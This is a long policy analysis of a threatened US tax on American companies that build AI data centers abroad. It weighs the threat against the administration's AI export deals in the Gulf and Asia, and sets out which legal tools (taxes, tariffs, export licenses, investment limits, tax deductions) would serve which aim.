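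Progress has been uneven. Washington is now threatening the Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK hynix with higher tariffs unless they expand production in the United States, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). SK hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana for the memory that goes into AI chips, but mass production won't start until the second half of 2029. Lee reports that SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm has dropped plans for two New York factories worth about $45 billion after struggling to get American permission to send equipment to its factory in Dalian, China. If that was the reason, Washington's restrictions on China led to the loss of one of the largest factory investments the United States had attracted.

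### Do data centers resemble chip factories?

Trump argues that the United States let chipmaking leave, which "was very destructive to our country", and that data centers could leave too.

A lot of chipmaking did leave the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that the American share of global chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022. This left the country dependent on factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and could blockade or invade. That danger is the best evidence for Trump's view that the loss was destructive.

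But American companies still take about half of the world's chip revenue, because many of them gave up manufacturing to concentrate on design. The Taiwanese government helped found TSMC in 1987 to make chips that other companies had designed. Nvidia started in 1993 without a factory of its own and could not have afforded one. A 300% tariff on foreign-made chips might have kept more factories in the United States, but it would also have made computers much more expensive and perhaps put Nvidia out of business in its early years. American companies lost much of the memory business in the 1980s to Japanese companies that made better and cheaper chips, so that work never "left" in Trump's sense.

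Data centers differ from chip factories in several ways that matter to the comparison.

TSMC said in 2024 that the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona would create about 6,000 permanent jobs, or one for every $11 million. Meta said the same year that a $10 billion data center in Louisiana would create about 500, or one for every $20 million. Both job estimates may be too high, because companies announce them when they want public support. Meta has since made its project much larger, but it probably won't hire proportionally more people, because most of the extra money is for machines.

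A country loses more skill when its chip factories move abroad than when its data centers do. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, and engineers spend years learning how to keep each one from ruining the product. The people who run the factory hold much of that knowledge, so a country that loses its factories gradually loses the knowledge too. A data center operator buys finished machines. Its staff need to be good electricians and technicians, but the hardest knowledge, of how to design chips and train models, stays with the engineers in California, so Finland will not learn to build Google's models by hosting its servers.

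The United States could probably bring back data centers faster than chip factories. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, after bringing in experienced workers from Taiwan. xAI set up its first Colossus data center in a disused Tennessee factory in about four months. Few companies can build that fast, but two or three years is common where power is available. AI chips also lose most of their commercial value within about six years, and a company that replaces them can decide again which country to put the new ones in.

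A supporter of the tax could point out that power lines and power plants last much longer than chips. Northern Virginia attracts data centers partly because it already has many, along with the cables, contractors and utility staff that serve them. If most of the industry moved abroad, this advantage would move with it, and recovering it could take a decade or more.

So far, the industry isn't leaving, and most of the world's new AI computing power still goes to the United States. Stargate, a private venture that Trump announced on his second day back in office, planned to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, and its main site in Texas is partly running, Fox Business reports. Chip companies closed American factories or stopped building them when they moved production to Asia, but Google and Microsoft are building far more at home than abroad.

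Trump's tariffs wouldn't work well against data centers abroad either. A tariff works on a company that makes something abroad and sells it to Americans, because customs officers can charge the importer at the border. A foreign data center that serves European customers sends almost nothing back to the United States, so Washington would have to tax the American owner to discourage it.

### Jobs and growth

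"The construction jobs are enormous," Trump said of data centers in August. Data centers can create many construction jobs, but only for a few years at a time. Meta expected up to 5,000 construction workers at its Louisiana site at the peak, ten times the site's permanent staff. According to WDBO's *Trump vows to block US companies from building data centers abroad* (2026), an Associated Press report, the boom has also raised wages for electricians and other skilled workers.

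Such workers are scarce, so if Google moved a project from Finland to Ohio, it would mostly hire people away from other jobs. Those workers might earn more, but the country would gain fewer jobs than the project filled.

Economists at the bank UBS estimate that the largest technology companies will spend as much as $1.8 trillion on AI next year, mostly on data centers. Goldman Sachs, another bank, estimates that AI investment will add 1 percentage point to American economic growth in 2026, out of a total of perhaps 2.5%. But when Goldman subtracts imports, the contribution falls to 0.2 points.

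The difference comes from the way economists calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced in a country:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion and so do imports. The two cancel out in GDP, because nobody in the United States produced the servers. The wages of the electricians who install them do count toward GDP, as does the concrete if it's American.

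Goldman's figures imply that about a fifth of the apparent boost is American production. As a very rough estimate, a project the size of Google's in Finland, worth about $15 billion, would therefore add $3 billion of output over two years, in an economy of more than $30 trillion. Trump would have to move dozens of such projects to the United States before the difference was visible in the national growth rate.

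These figures leave out what happens after construction. An American data center that serves foreign customers earns export revenue every year and usually pays local property tax, and both are good reasons to want it. But American shareholders also receive much of the profit from a Google data center in Finland, and American companies such as Nvidia earn money from the chips in it.

The economic case for building at home is therefore sound but modest for the country as a whole. It can be much stronger for a small town, where a single data center may pay a large share of the property tax. But the town also has to live with the noise, the new power lines and any effects on its water supply.

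### Ballot measures, polls and the midterms

Many towns have decided against data centers. Bragg cites a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, of 53 local and state ballot measures on data centers in 13 states in 2026. Voters chose to limit development in 52 of them. These votes aren't a fair sample of the country, since opponents are more likely to force a vote where they expect to win. But national polls also show opposition. Gallup found in May that most Americans opposed a data center in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment, electricity and water, and the CNBC survey found that opponents outnumbered supporters by about five to one.

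The opposition doesn't closely follow party lines. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order banning construction of large data centers for a year, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law meant to keep their energy costs off household bills. In Texas, Democrats used data centers against Governor Greg Abbott, who had signed Trump's pledge.

Bragg writes that Democratic challengers used AI policy to defeat Republicans in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania in the midterms that gave their party control of Congress. It is hard to know how many votes the issue changed, because the same voters were also unhappy about prices in general, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. But politicians in both parties now have reason to think that supporting data centers is risky.

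Trump has responded by telling communities to bargain. In July he told governors and executives, "You can't fight it. You have to go with it." In August he warned that a place that turned down a data center would be "left behind". By November he was telling towns to take the companies' money and "make them pay you".

This is sensible advice for a town with a good site, because a technology company that has found land and power can afford to pay a great deal for permission to build. The Associated Press reports that some companies are already promising to accept fewer public subsidies, keep fewer secrets and give more money to places that let them build. But money may not solve the problem for a town that worries mainly about water or noise. Towns also compete with each other, and Trump's warning that somebody else will take the money encourages them to settle for less.

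The threat against building abroad would strengthen the towns' bargaining position. If every town in Ohio demands a large payment, Google can now compare the total with the cost of building in Finland. A heavy tax on the Finnish site would make Google more willing to pay in Ohio. But the tax would also lead companies to propose more projects in the United States, which would cause more local fights. Where voters refuse a project, the company may build in neither place.

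### Is the China argument a way to sell construction at home?

Trump made the threat seventeen days after the midterms, in the same news conference where he urged towns to accept data centers. A skeptic could suspect that he invoked China mostly to persuade those towns, because beating China sounds like a more public-spirited reason to accept a data center than helping Meta grow.

There is decent evidence that the administration uses China this way. Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the permitting bill as a matter of national security in the competition with China, and that Trump presented it similarly when he signed it. The law covers pipelines and mines as well as data centers, and its supporters had wanted something like it for years. In March, Trump said that data center companies "need some PR help". When he first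 objected to Google's Finnish project in September, the reasons reporters quoted were American permits and the enormous economic value of AI. In November, after voters had punished the industry, China became his reason for keeping data centers at home.

The argument about a race with China is older than the backlash against data centers. It appeared in Trump's AI order of January 2025 and throughout that July's Action Plan, before most voters had an opinion on data centers. The administration has also acted on it where there was little to gain politically at home, as with the Commerce Department's rule on remote access to chips, which few voters will hear of.

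Trump's threat would push more data centers into American towns, where they have angered voters. If he mainly wanted to reduce that anger, he could let companies build more of them in Finland. This suggests that he wants the data centers in the United States, though he may want them for growth and prestige as much as for the race with China.

Trump may well believe the China argument and also find it useful, as politicians often do. The evidence for the political motive is mostly about timing and presentation, which can show that the argument is convenient but not that he is insincere. That evidence is still a reason to be careful with the claim that China will take the data centers, since Trump would benefit from telling reluctant towns this whether or not it was true.

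## How the threat conflicts with promoting American AI abroad

The Trump administration has also cited competition with China as a reason to put American AI in other countries. On 18 November 2026, two days before Trump's threat, the White House announced that an American consortium would build a cloud computing system for Malaysia's government, according to Stan's *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* (2026). Three days after the threat, the Commerce Department agreed to let American companies run up to 200,000 advanced chips in Qatar.

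### The export program

The policy of promoting American AI abroad dates from July 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on exporting the American AI "technology stack", meaning all the hardware and software in a working AI system. He signed it on the same day as the order on faster data center permits. The export order's stated aims are to spread American AI around the world and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Under it, the Commerce Department chooses groups of companies and helps them sell complete AI systems to foreign buyers.

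Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) lists five layers that each consortium had to offer:

- hardware, which under the order includes chips and servers as well as storage, networking and cloud services;
- systems for preparing and labeling data;
- AI models;
- security;
- applications, for instance in health care or farming.

Applicants must also name the countries they want to sell to and explain who will build, own and operate the data centers. Trump's own order therefore anticipated that some of these exports would involve data centers abroad, and it did not rule out American builders.

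To apply, one company acts as the "anchor" and recruits suppliers for the layers it lacks. Commerce took applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and received 78. On 16 November it named the first 33 consortia. Their 19 anchor companies include Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from what officials call a "menu". The chosen groups also get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. But IANS points out that being chosen does not win them any contracts, and they still have to find customers.

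A second route was due to open on 30 November for groups formed around a single foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the deal requires. An American company could in principle have asked Trump's Commerce Department for help with a data center abroad ten days after he threatened to tax such centers. The department is also setting up what the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) calls the "primary national gateway" for exporting American AI.

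Commerce named the 33 consortia on the day it released its rule against Chinese remote access to chips. Those two policies fit together well, since American companies sell AI to nearly everyone while Chinese companies can't use the best chips through a third country. A tax on building data centers abroad is much harder to reconcile with them.

Some AI exports don't need a foreign data center. Salesforce is selling AI agents that run on its existing cloud platform, and a customer abroad could use them from servers in Virginia if local law allowed. But several of the deals from Trump's trip to Manila are for "sovereign" clouds, which a government controls and usually keeps inside its borders. The Philippines and Malaysia would each get one based on American technology. In Brunei, a telecommunications company intends to award a contract worth nearly $1 billion for a data center with American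 suppliers. Stan notes that several of the technology deals are intentions, offers or negotiations rather than signed contracts. According to IANS's *Trump puts limits on Quad AI plan* (2026), Trump gave no indication that his tax would apply to the Philippine and Malaysian agreements when he described them.

### The Gulf agreements

The biggest project is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). During Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced that the Emirati company G42 would build a 5-gigawatt AI campus there. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate the first gigawatt, with chips from Nvidia. Reuters reported that month that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country.

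In return, the UAE promised to strengthen protections against the diversion of American technology and to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own.

Chip licenses have covered much less than the planned data center capacity. In November 2025 Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. At very roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or little more than 1% of the capacity planned in Abu Dhabi. American companies get separate licenses for their own sites, and Microsoft had already received some for the UAE.

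In Saudi Arabia, Humain announced several deals that same month with American companies, which Northey and Marshall (2025), in *Trump touts AI deals, ‘superstar’ Zeldin*, describe:

- Elon Musk's xAI planned to help build and operate data centers across the kingdom, starting with one of 500 megawatts.
- Amazon planned to build an "AI Zone" in Riyadh with Humain, for customers worldwide.
- AMD and Cisco were considering a gigawatt of AI infrastructure with Humain by 2030. Cisco's announcement included a first project of 100 megawatts.

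The American startup Luma AI also planned to become a customer of Project Halo, a 2-gigawatt Saudi project. Some of these plans may overlap, so adding them up could count the same capacity twice.

A year before his threat, Trump praised the agreements with Saudi Arabia as "groundbreaking" in a week when American companies were promising to build data centers there. That praise conflicts with the threat regardless of how much of the Gulf capacity is running, which is hard to establish because companies publicize planned totals far more than finished buildings. G42 expected to open the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi in 2026.

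The Qatar deal is the clearest case because it came after the threat. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company, QAI, may receive 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. The conditions cover physical and remote access to the chips, and operators must check who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

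The 200,000 chips for American operators would need about 0.4 gigawatts, at two kilowatts each. Google's €13 billion might pay for about the same capacity in Finland, if the sum includes chips. Trump cited China as the reason the Finnish project must not happen. Three days later, his Commerce Department said the Qatari project "secures America's status as the world's leading SI power".

More Middle Eastern deals followed. Nvidia said on 30 November that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its newest chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones report. Israel, the UAE and Qatar also joined an AI pact with the United States in November. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) links their cooperation to the administration's wish to reduce China's advantage in technology.

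#### Which Gulf projects could the tax affect?

*Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), from the Middle East business publication MEED, describes the threat as a new policy risk for a $153 billion pipeline of projects in the region. That total is an upper limit on what the tax could affect, because Trump threatened American companies that build abroad, and local companies are building much of the Gulf's capacity.

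At the Abu Dhabi campus, who would pay depends on how the tax is worded. G42 is the builder, so a tax on construction might cost OpenAI and Oracle nothing, but a tax on operating foreign sites could cost them a great deal. Amazon and xAI look more exposed to a construction tax because both announced that they would help with construction. Commerce describes data centers in Qatar as "operated by" American companies, while Morningstar describes them as "owned by" American companies. The difference matters because a company could operate a data center in a building rented from a Qatari landlord without having built anything.

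The Qatar deal is weak evidence that Commerce isn't treating the threat as policy. Officials had probably been negotiating for months and may simply have gone ahead with an announcement they had already prepared.

### Market share or American soil

The administration also justifies AI exports as a way to win the race. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump's advisers wrote that other countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States failed to meet foreign demand for AI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the United States would have won the race if American technology had about 80% of the world market in five years, and lost if the world was running on Huawei chips and DeepSeek models.

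Suppose Malaysia's tax office moves its records to an American cloud. Its programmers learn the American company's tools and write their software around them. Switching to Huawei later would mean rewriting the software and retraining the staff, so the office will probably stay. The American company can spend its profits on research, and Washington gains influence because it could cut off new chips or updates. If the office starts with Huawei instead, China gains the same advantages.

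Telecommunications is the best precedent for this argument. Huawei sold cheap, good equipment to phone companies around the world, and the United States had no large manufacturer of its own to offer instead. When Britain decided in 2020 that Huawei was a security risk, it had to give phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove the equipment from their 5G networks.

AI models are easier to replace than phone masts. A customer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. Chinese developers also give away many of their models, which run well on Nvidia chips in an American company's data center. So even if American companies supplied most of the world's chips and cloud services, they might not supply most of its models.

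Trump's threat relies on the opposite view, that the United States wins by keeping the machines on its own soil. Section by section the two arguments make different assumptions:

| | Winning by market share | Winning by keeping AI at home |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosts | They will keep American systems and respect American conditions. | They may let China in, or the United States may lose the site in a crisis. |
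| Chinese suppliers | They will take the customers that American companies turn away. | They can't replace American companies, or those customers matter less than control of the machines. |
| Scarce chips | There are enough for foreign customers too, or foreign sites can put them to use sooner. | A chip abroad is one that Americans can't use at home. |

Exports can pull a country away from China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. But the Gulf is a dangerous place for data centers. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. More attacks like these, or proof that chips had gone to China from an American-run site in the Gulf, would strengthen the case for keeping important computers in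 the United States. The case for exports would be stronger after several years of inspections that found no violations.

**Chinese suppliers.** In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said her country would use 3,000 Huawei AI chips in a national project. Sacks cited this as proof that China was ready to compete abroad, but Malaysia withdrew the statement within a day or so. Huawei still makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and Chinese companies want most of them for use at home. Large Huawei exports would make the market-share argument urgent. Until Huawei exports at that scale, American companies can probably turn away some foreign customers for AI computing without losing them to China, though this is less true of ordinary cloud services.

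If chips are scarcer than electricity, American companies lose the computing power of the 100,000 chips sold to QAI. The other 200,000 would still be available to the American companies that operate them. If electricity is scarcer, chips in Qatar may be running before the same chips in Ohio would have a power line.

The worry about hosts applies much more to the Gulf states than to Finland, because the Gulf states buy a lot of Chinese technology and sell China a lot of oil. Someone who accepted the home-soil argument would normally restrict Qatar first. The administration approved Qatar and threatened Finland, so neither argument explains its choices very well.

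### The Quad's "SI accelerator"

Three days before his threat, Trump made a version of the race argument in which Australia, India and Japan help the United States win. At the Quad summit in Manila on 17 November, he said he wanted AI to be "dominated by nations that share our values", according to *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026).

Jha (2026), in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)*, reported that the group's foreign ministers had announced the accelerator in Atlanta on 31 October, along with more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific. According to the leaders' statement, which appears as the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), the accelerator is meant to help other countries in the region use AI by coordinating and funding "access, deployment, and technical assistance".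 A footnote explains that in the three partner countries "Super Intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence.

Back in Washington, Trump described the accelerator in more ambitious terms. IANS reports that he said it was "aligning our four countries to develop superintelligence", and then that the United States would join only "on a limited basis" because it was keeping the technology at home. He did not say how the partners would divide the work or what research the United States would share.

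The mismatch may come from the administration's vocabulary. A program that helps Pacific islands use translation software counts as SI, but the name suggests a joint project to build the world's most powerful machine, which would be a good reason to be careful about sharing. It's unclear whether Trump misunderstood the program or had decided to change it.

The limit probably does the partners little harm, because $85 million buys only about two megawatts of capacity at the prices of large AI data centers. The threat could harm them far more, since it would apply to Google's planned gigawatt site in India and to the American clouds that already serve Australia and Japan. If those companies stopped expanding, the three countries would have less of the "trusted" AI that the accelerator is supposed to provide.

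### Could the policies fit together?

Letting foreigners own the buildings could reconcile Trump's threat with promoting American AI abroad. American companies would sell the chips and software, and a company such as QAI or Brunei's Unified National Networks would own the site. This takes Trump's words literally, since he threatened only American companies that build. But it would give up the control that comes with American ownership, which the Commerce Department seems to value. The department reserved two-thirds of Qatar's chips for American operators, and the 16 November rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security also favored American-owned companies.

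Trump could instead exempt allies. This would protect most of the American data centers in Europe and Japan, as well as most of the export program's richest customers. It would also exempt Finland, the only country he named as a target. The exemption would not cover the Gulf states unless he defined "ally" very loosely.

An exemption for countries that invest in the United States would match his behavior better. The UAE promised to match its own data centers with equally powerful ones in the United States. Saudi Arabia's crown prince promised to invest up to $1 trillion in the country, and the Commerce Department presented the Qatar deal as a continuation of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. Google's Finnish project gives Trump nothing comparable to announce. On this reading, the threat is meant to start a negotiation, and foreign data centers are acceptable if the United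 States gets enough in return. That would be a coherent trade policy, but it has little to do with whether China can access the machines.

Keeping large training sites in the United States while letting companies run finished models abroad best fits the concern about superintelligence. The most advanced development would stay at home, and foreign customers could still buy American services from nearby data centers. But the same chips can both train and run models, so officials would have to limit the size of each foreign site or inspect how its chips were being used. A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would be hard to present as a site that only runs models for local customers.

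Trump suggested none of these solutions in the remarks that reporters quoted. When Commerce announced the Qatar deal, the department did not mention the tax or an exemption from it.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump's officials have since repealed, included a compromise. American cloud companies could get broad permission to put advanced chips abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. Epoch AI's figures suggest that American companies together keep about four-fifths or more of their AI computing power at home, so a new 50% minimum would still allow most foreign projects. Trump would need a much higher minimum to stop Google's project in Finland.

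## Which penalty would serve which aim

Trump said American companies could build data centers abroad if they paid a tax. Under American law, he has more power to forbid such projects than to tax them. Only Congress can create a tax, but the Commerce Department can refuse chip licenses without a vote, and a president who declares an emergency can block many foreign transactions. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Trump Threatens a “Tremendous Tax” on Companies That Build Data Centers Overseas* that Trump mentioned a ban, a tax and penalties together, although each would require a different legal process.

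The penalties also suit different aims. Trump's case for the threat includes at least three: denying China computing power, keeping jobs in the United States, and increasing the country's own computing power.

| Instrument | Who has to approve it | Aim it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on building abroad | Congress | Jobs at home |
| Levy on exported servers | Nobody can, because the Constitution forbids it | None |
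| Tariffs | The president, usually after an investigation | Factory jobs |
| Refusal of chip licenses | The Commerce Department | Denying China computing power |
| Limits on investment abroad | Congress, or the president in an emergency | Denying China money and computing power |
| Pressure through contracts and permits | The president and federal agencies | Jobs at home, one project at a time |
| Faster tax deductions for equipment | Congress, which has already passed them | American computing power |

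### A tax passed by Congress

Tax bills must start in the House of Representatives. Congress could, for example, charge American companies a percentage of whatever they or their foreign subsidiaries spend on data centers abroad. The courts would probably uphold such a tax. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a one-time tax on American shareholders for profits their foreign companies had kept overseas, so the foreign location alone is unlikely to be an obstacle.

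The votes would be harder to get. Republicans control Congress only until early January. A special budget procedure lets the Senate pass taxes with a simple majority, but it takes weeks, and Trump would first need a bill. Once Republicans lose control, he would need Democrats. Members of both parties also have little to gain from a tax meant to bring more data centers to their districts. About three-quarters of voters in this year's election told the Associated Press that they opposed a new data center in their community, according to Semblen's summary.

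The Democrats' plan targets data centers in the United States. In August Ron Wyden, the party's senior member on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed ending their investment tax incentives. The plan would also tax their operators' gross receipts, according to Roundtable Weekly, the newsletter of a real estate lobby that objects to it. If Congress taxed data centers at home and abroad equally, it would raise money but give companies no reason to prefer Ohio to Finland.

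One of Trump's drafting problems is that a tax on companies that "build" could miss those that rent their sites. Wyden's white paper, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), addresses this by proposing to tax the "data center operator", generally whoever runs the site and can sell its services, even if someone else owns it.

The rate would have to be high to change many plans. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that a 15.6% tax on data center construction in the United States would cause companies to move, cancel or delay about 20% of what they plan to build there between 2026 and 2030. The group was arguing against chip tariffs that would cost its members money, so the estimate may be too high. Even if companies reacted that strongly abroad, about four-fifths of what they plan to build there would go ahead on schedule.

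A 15.6% tax on Google's €13 billion plan for Finland would come to about €2 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could afford to pay that, since it recently spent $51 billion on buildings and equipment in a single quarter, according to Ehsan. A much higher rate might stop the project, but Google would not necessarily build it in Ohio instead.

A tax would also do little about China. An American company that paid it could still rent chips to any customer the export rules allowed. The tax would serve the jobs aim better, if companies build at home what they give up abroad.

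### A levy on exported servers

Trump could try to tax the servers instead of the buildings, but the Constitution says, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." This ban binds Congress as well as the president, and the Supreme Court has enforced it strictly. In 1996 the Court struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods, and in 1998 it barred the government from charging exporters a harbor fee based on the value of their cargo.

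Even a lawful levy would miss many of the machines, because a server assembled in Taiwan can go straight to Finland without being exported from the United States.

The administration has nevertheless found ways to collect money on sales abroad. In August 2025 it agreed to give Nvidia and AMD licenses to sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025) calls this in effect an export tariff, but suggests it may survive in court. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the deal as "the model and the beta test" and said other industries might follow.

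The administration collects its 25% charge on the H200 as an import tariff, which the Constitution allows, even though the buyer is in China. The chips go from Taiwan to the United States for testing before they go to China, and the government charges the tariff when they enter the United States.

Trump could try to copy either arrangement for Finland. Commerce would first have to require a license for chips going there, and then grant it only in exchange for a payment or on the condition that the chips pass through the United States first. A court might see this as an export tax under another name. The 2018 export control law also bars the government from charging a fee to consider a license application.

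Nvidia had little reason to sue over the 15%, because the alternative was selling nothing to China. Google can already send chips to Finland without paying, so it would have much more reason to go to court.

### Tariffs

Tariffs, Trump's favorite economic penalty, became harder to use in February 2026. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not let the president impose them. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports, and Trump had claimed that this included taxing them. The majority disagreed, partly because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

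The president can still use the act to block transactions after the ruling. Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained in his dissent that a president could now stop all imports from a country but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. Similarly, if Trump declared an emergency over data centers abroad, the act might let him ban some of the projects, but it would not authorize the "tremendous tax" he promised.

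Other trade laws still allow tariffs. Section 232 of a 1962 law allows them on imports that threaten national security, after the Commerce Department investigates. Section 301 of a 1974 law allows them in response to unfair practices by foreign governments, after the president's trade office investigates. In July the administration put duties of at least 10% on goods from about 60 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026).

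None of these laws fits a data center in Finland well, because such a center ships almost nothing to the United States. Trump could instead put a tariff on Finnish paper or machinery, but that would punish Finnish exporters for Google's decision. To use Section 301, he would also have to argue that Finland had treated American commerce unfairly by accepting an American investment.

Bloomberg reports that in July Trump vowed new tariffs on the European Union in retaliation for a $1 billion fine on Google. Less than two months later, he complained that Google wanted to invest in an EU country.

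Tariffs on hardware could also reduce construction at home, unless the administration keeps its exemption for data centers. In August, Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considers Semiconductor Tariffs On Data Center Servers* that the administration was considering chip tariffs that would cover servers and might be phased in.

### Refusing chip licenses

The Commerce Department already has the strongest tool for keeping AI computing power out of a foreign data center. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a license for advanced chips and then deny it. The controls cover many chips made in Taiwan, because the factories use American technology or the chips have American designs. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Finland would avoid an export tax but might still need a license.

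Commerce can write such a rule without Congress, and the 2018 law exempts most of its decisions from the usual lawsuits over agency action. A company that breaks the rules can face a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, which may be the closest thing in existing law to the "tremendous penalties" Trump promised. But no current rule forbids Google to build a data center in Finland for European customers.

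Export controls can work quickly. *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that at least two chipmakers suspended some shipments in response to the rule of 16 November, within four days of its appearance.

A license rule suits the China aim because officials can base each decision on who will use the chips. It is a poor fit for the jobs aim because the 2018 law is about national security and foreign policy, and it allows officials to restrict exports only as far as necessary and after considering the effect on the American economy. A license refusal meant to bring electricians' jobs to Ohio would be hard to defend under that law, even if a judge never reviewed it.

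Licenses also restrict AI chips better than they restrict data centers in general. As Deutscher notes, Amazon's foreign data centers contain many AI chips but also run ordinary services, and some are older than today's language models. Commerce could block the AI chips, but Amazon could still build the site and fill it with ordinary processors.

### Limits on investment abroad

The United States already bars American investors from putting money into certain Chinese work on AI, advanced chips and quantum computing, and requires them to tell the Treasury Department about some other deals. President Biden ordered these limits in 2023, the Treasury began applying them in January 2025, and Congress wrote a broader version into law that December.

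The law is aimed at China and a few other adversaries, so it does not cover a Google data center in Finland, though Congress could add countries. Trump could also try the 1977 emergency act, which lets a president prohibit transactions in property that foreigners have an interest in. This might cover buying land from a Finnish seller or hiring a Finnish builder. To use the act, he would have to declare an unusual and extraordinary threat that came largely from abroad. Judges rarely question such declarations, but they might be more willing to question one used to ban investment in a NATO ally.

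The same tool would make more sense if officials aimed it at Chinese tenants. A limit on financing data centers whose main users are Chinese could stop some of the American investment in Southeast Asia that Trump's threat would miss, although the companies might borrow elsewhere.

### Pressure through contracts and permits

Trump may not need a new law to discourage companies from building data centers abroad. The companies he threatened sell cloud services to the federal government and need its approval for mergers, some power projects and certain chip exports. Officials could let them know that canceling a project in Finland would help them win contracts and approvals.

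This kind of pressure can end with a company pledging more investment at home while keeping its production abroad, as it did with Apple. In May 2025 Trump threatened a tariff of at least 25% on iPhones made outside the United States. That August Apple raised its planned American investment to $600 billion, and Trump said companies investing in the United States would be exempt from a coming chip tariff. Apple continued to make iPhones in India. Google could likewise announce a large project in Ohio, much of it probably already planned, and keep its Finnish sites.

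Formal pressure through contracts has legal limits. The president can set rules for federal contractors in the interest of "economy and efficiency", but several courts blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors because they thought it exceeded that power. A rule about data centers in Finland would have even less to do with the price or quality of what the government buys. The contracts may also be too small to give the government much leverage. The Pentagon's main cloud program, split among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, is worth up to $9 billion over several years.

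Restricting permits would be a poor penalty because Trump wants more data centers at home. If Washington delayed Google's power line in Ohio because of the company's plans in Finland, the United States would lose data center capacity. The new permitting law would also make it harder for Trump to withdraw existing permits.

This approach works best against one visible project at a time. It might persuade Google to drop part of its Finnish plan, but it would hardly affect the 24 data centers that Microsoft added across five continents in the quarter that ended in September.

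### How the tax code already favors equipment at home

Congress already rewards companies for putting servers in the United States. The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 permanently restored a full first-year deduction for most new business equipment under Section 168(k). Equipment used mainly outside the country does not qualify. Under Section 168(g), the company must deduct the cost of that equipment in equal annual amounts over a longer period, which is five years for computers. It normally gets only half a year's deduction in the first year, so the last half falls in the sixth.

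Suppose an American company buys $1 billion of servers and pays the federal corporate tax rate of 21%. If it uses the servers in the United States, it can deduct the full $1 billion in the first year and save $210 million in tax. If it uses them abroad, it deducts $100 million in the first year and saves $21 million.

| | Tax saved on servers in the US | Tax saved on servers abroad |
|---|---|---|
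| Year 1 | $210 million | $21 million |
| Years 2 to 5 | None | $42 million a year |
| Year 6 | None | $21 million |
| Total | $210 million | $210 million |

The totals are the same, so most of the advantage comes from timing. Money saved earlier is worth more because the company can invest it or borrow less. If the company discounts future savings by 8% a year, the foreign schedule is worth about $174 million today. The American location is then worth $36 million more, or 3.6% of the price of the servers.

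The example assumes that the company has enough taxable profit to use a billion-dollar deduction in one year. It also leaves out state taxes, and many states do not follow the federal changes, as BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know* explains. The building itself gets almost no advantage from being in the United States, because a company writes it off over 39 years there and 40 abroad.

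The biggest complication is that American companies often own foreign data centers through foreign subsidiaries. The subsidiary pays tax in the host country, and its American parent owes a minimum tax of roughly 12.6% on the profit, minus a credit for most of the foreign tax. Finland's corporate tax rate in 2026 is 20%, so the credit would often cancel the American tax on profit earned there. A slower deduction matters much less to a company that owes little or no American tax on the profit.

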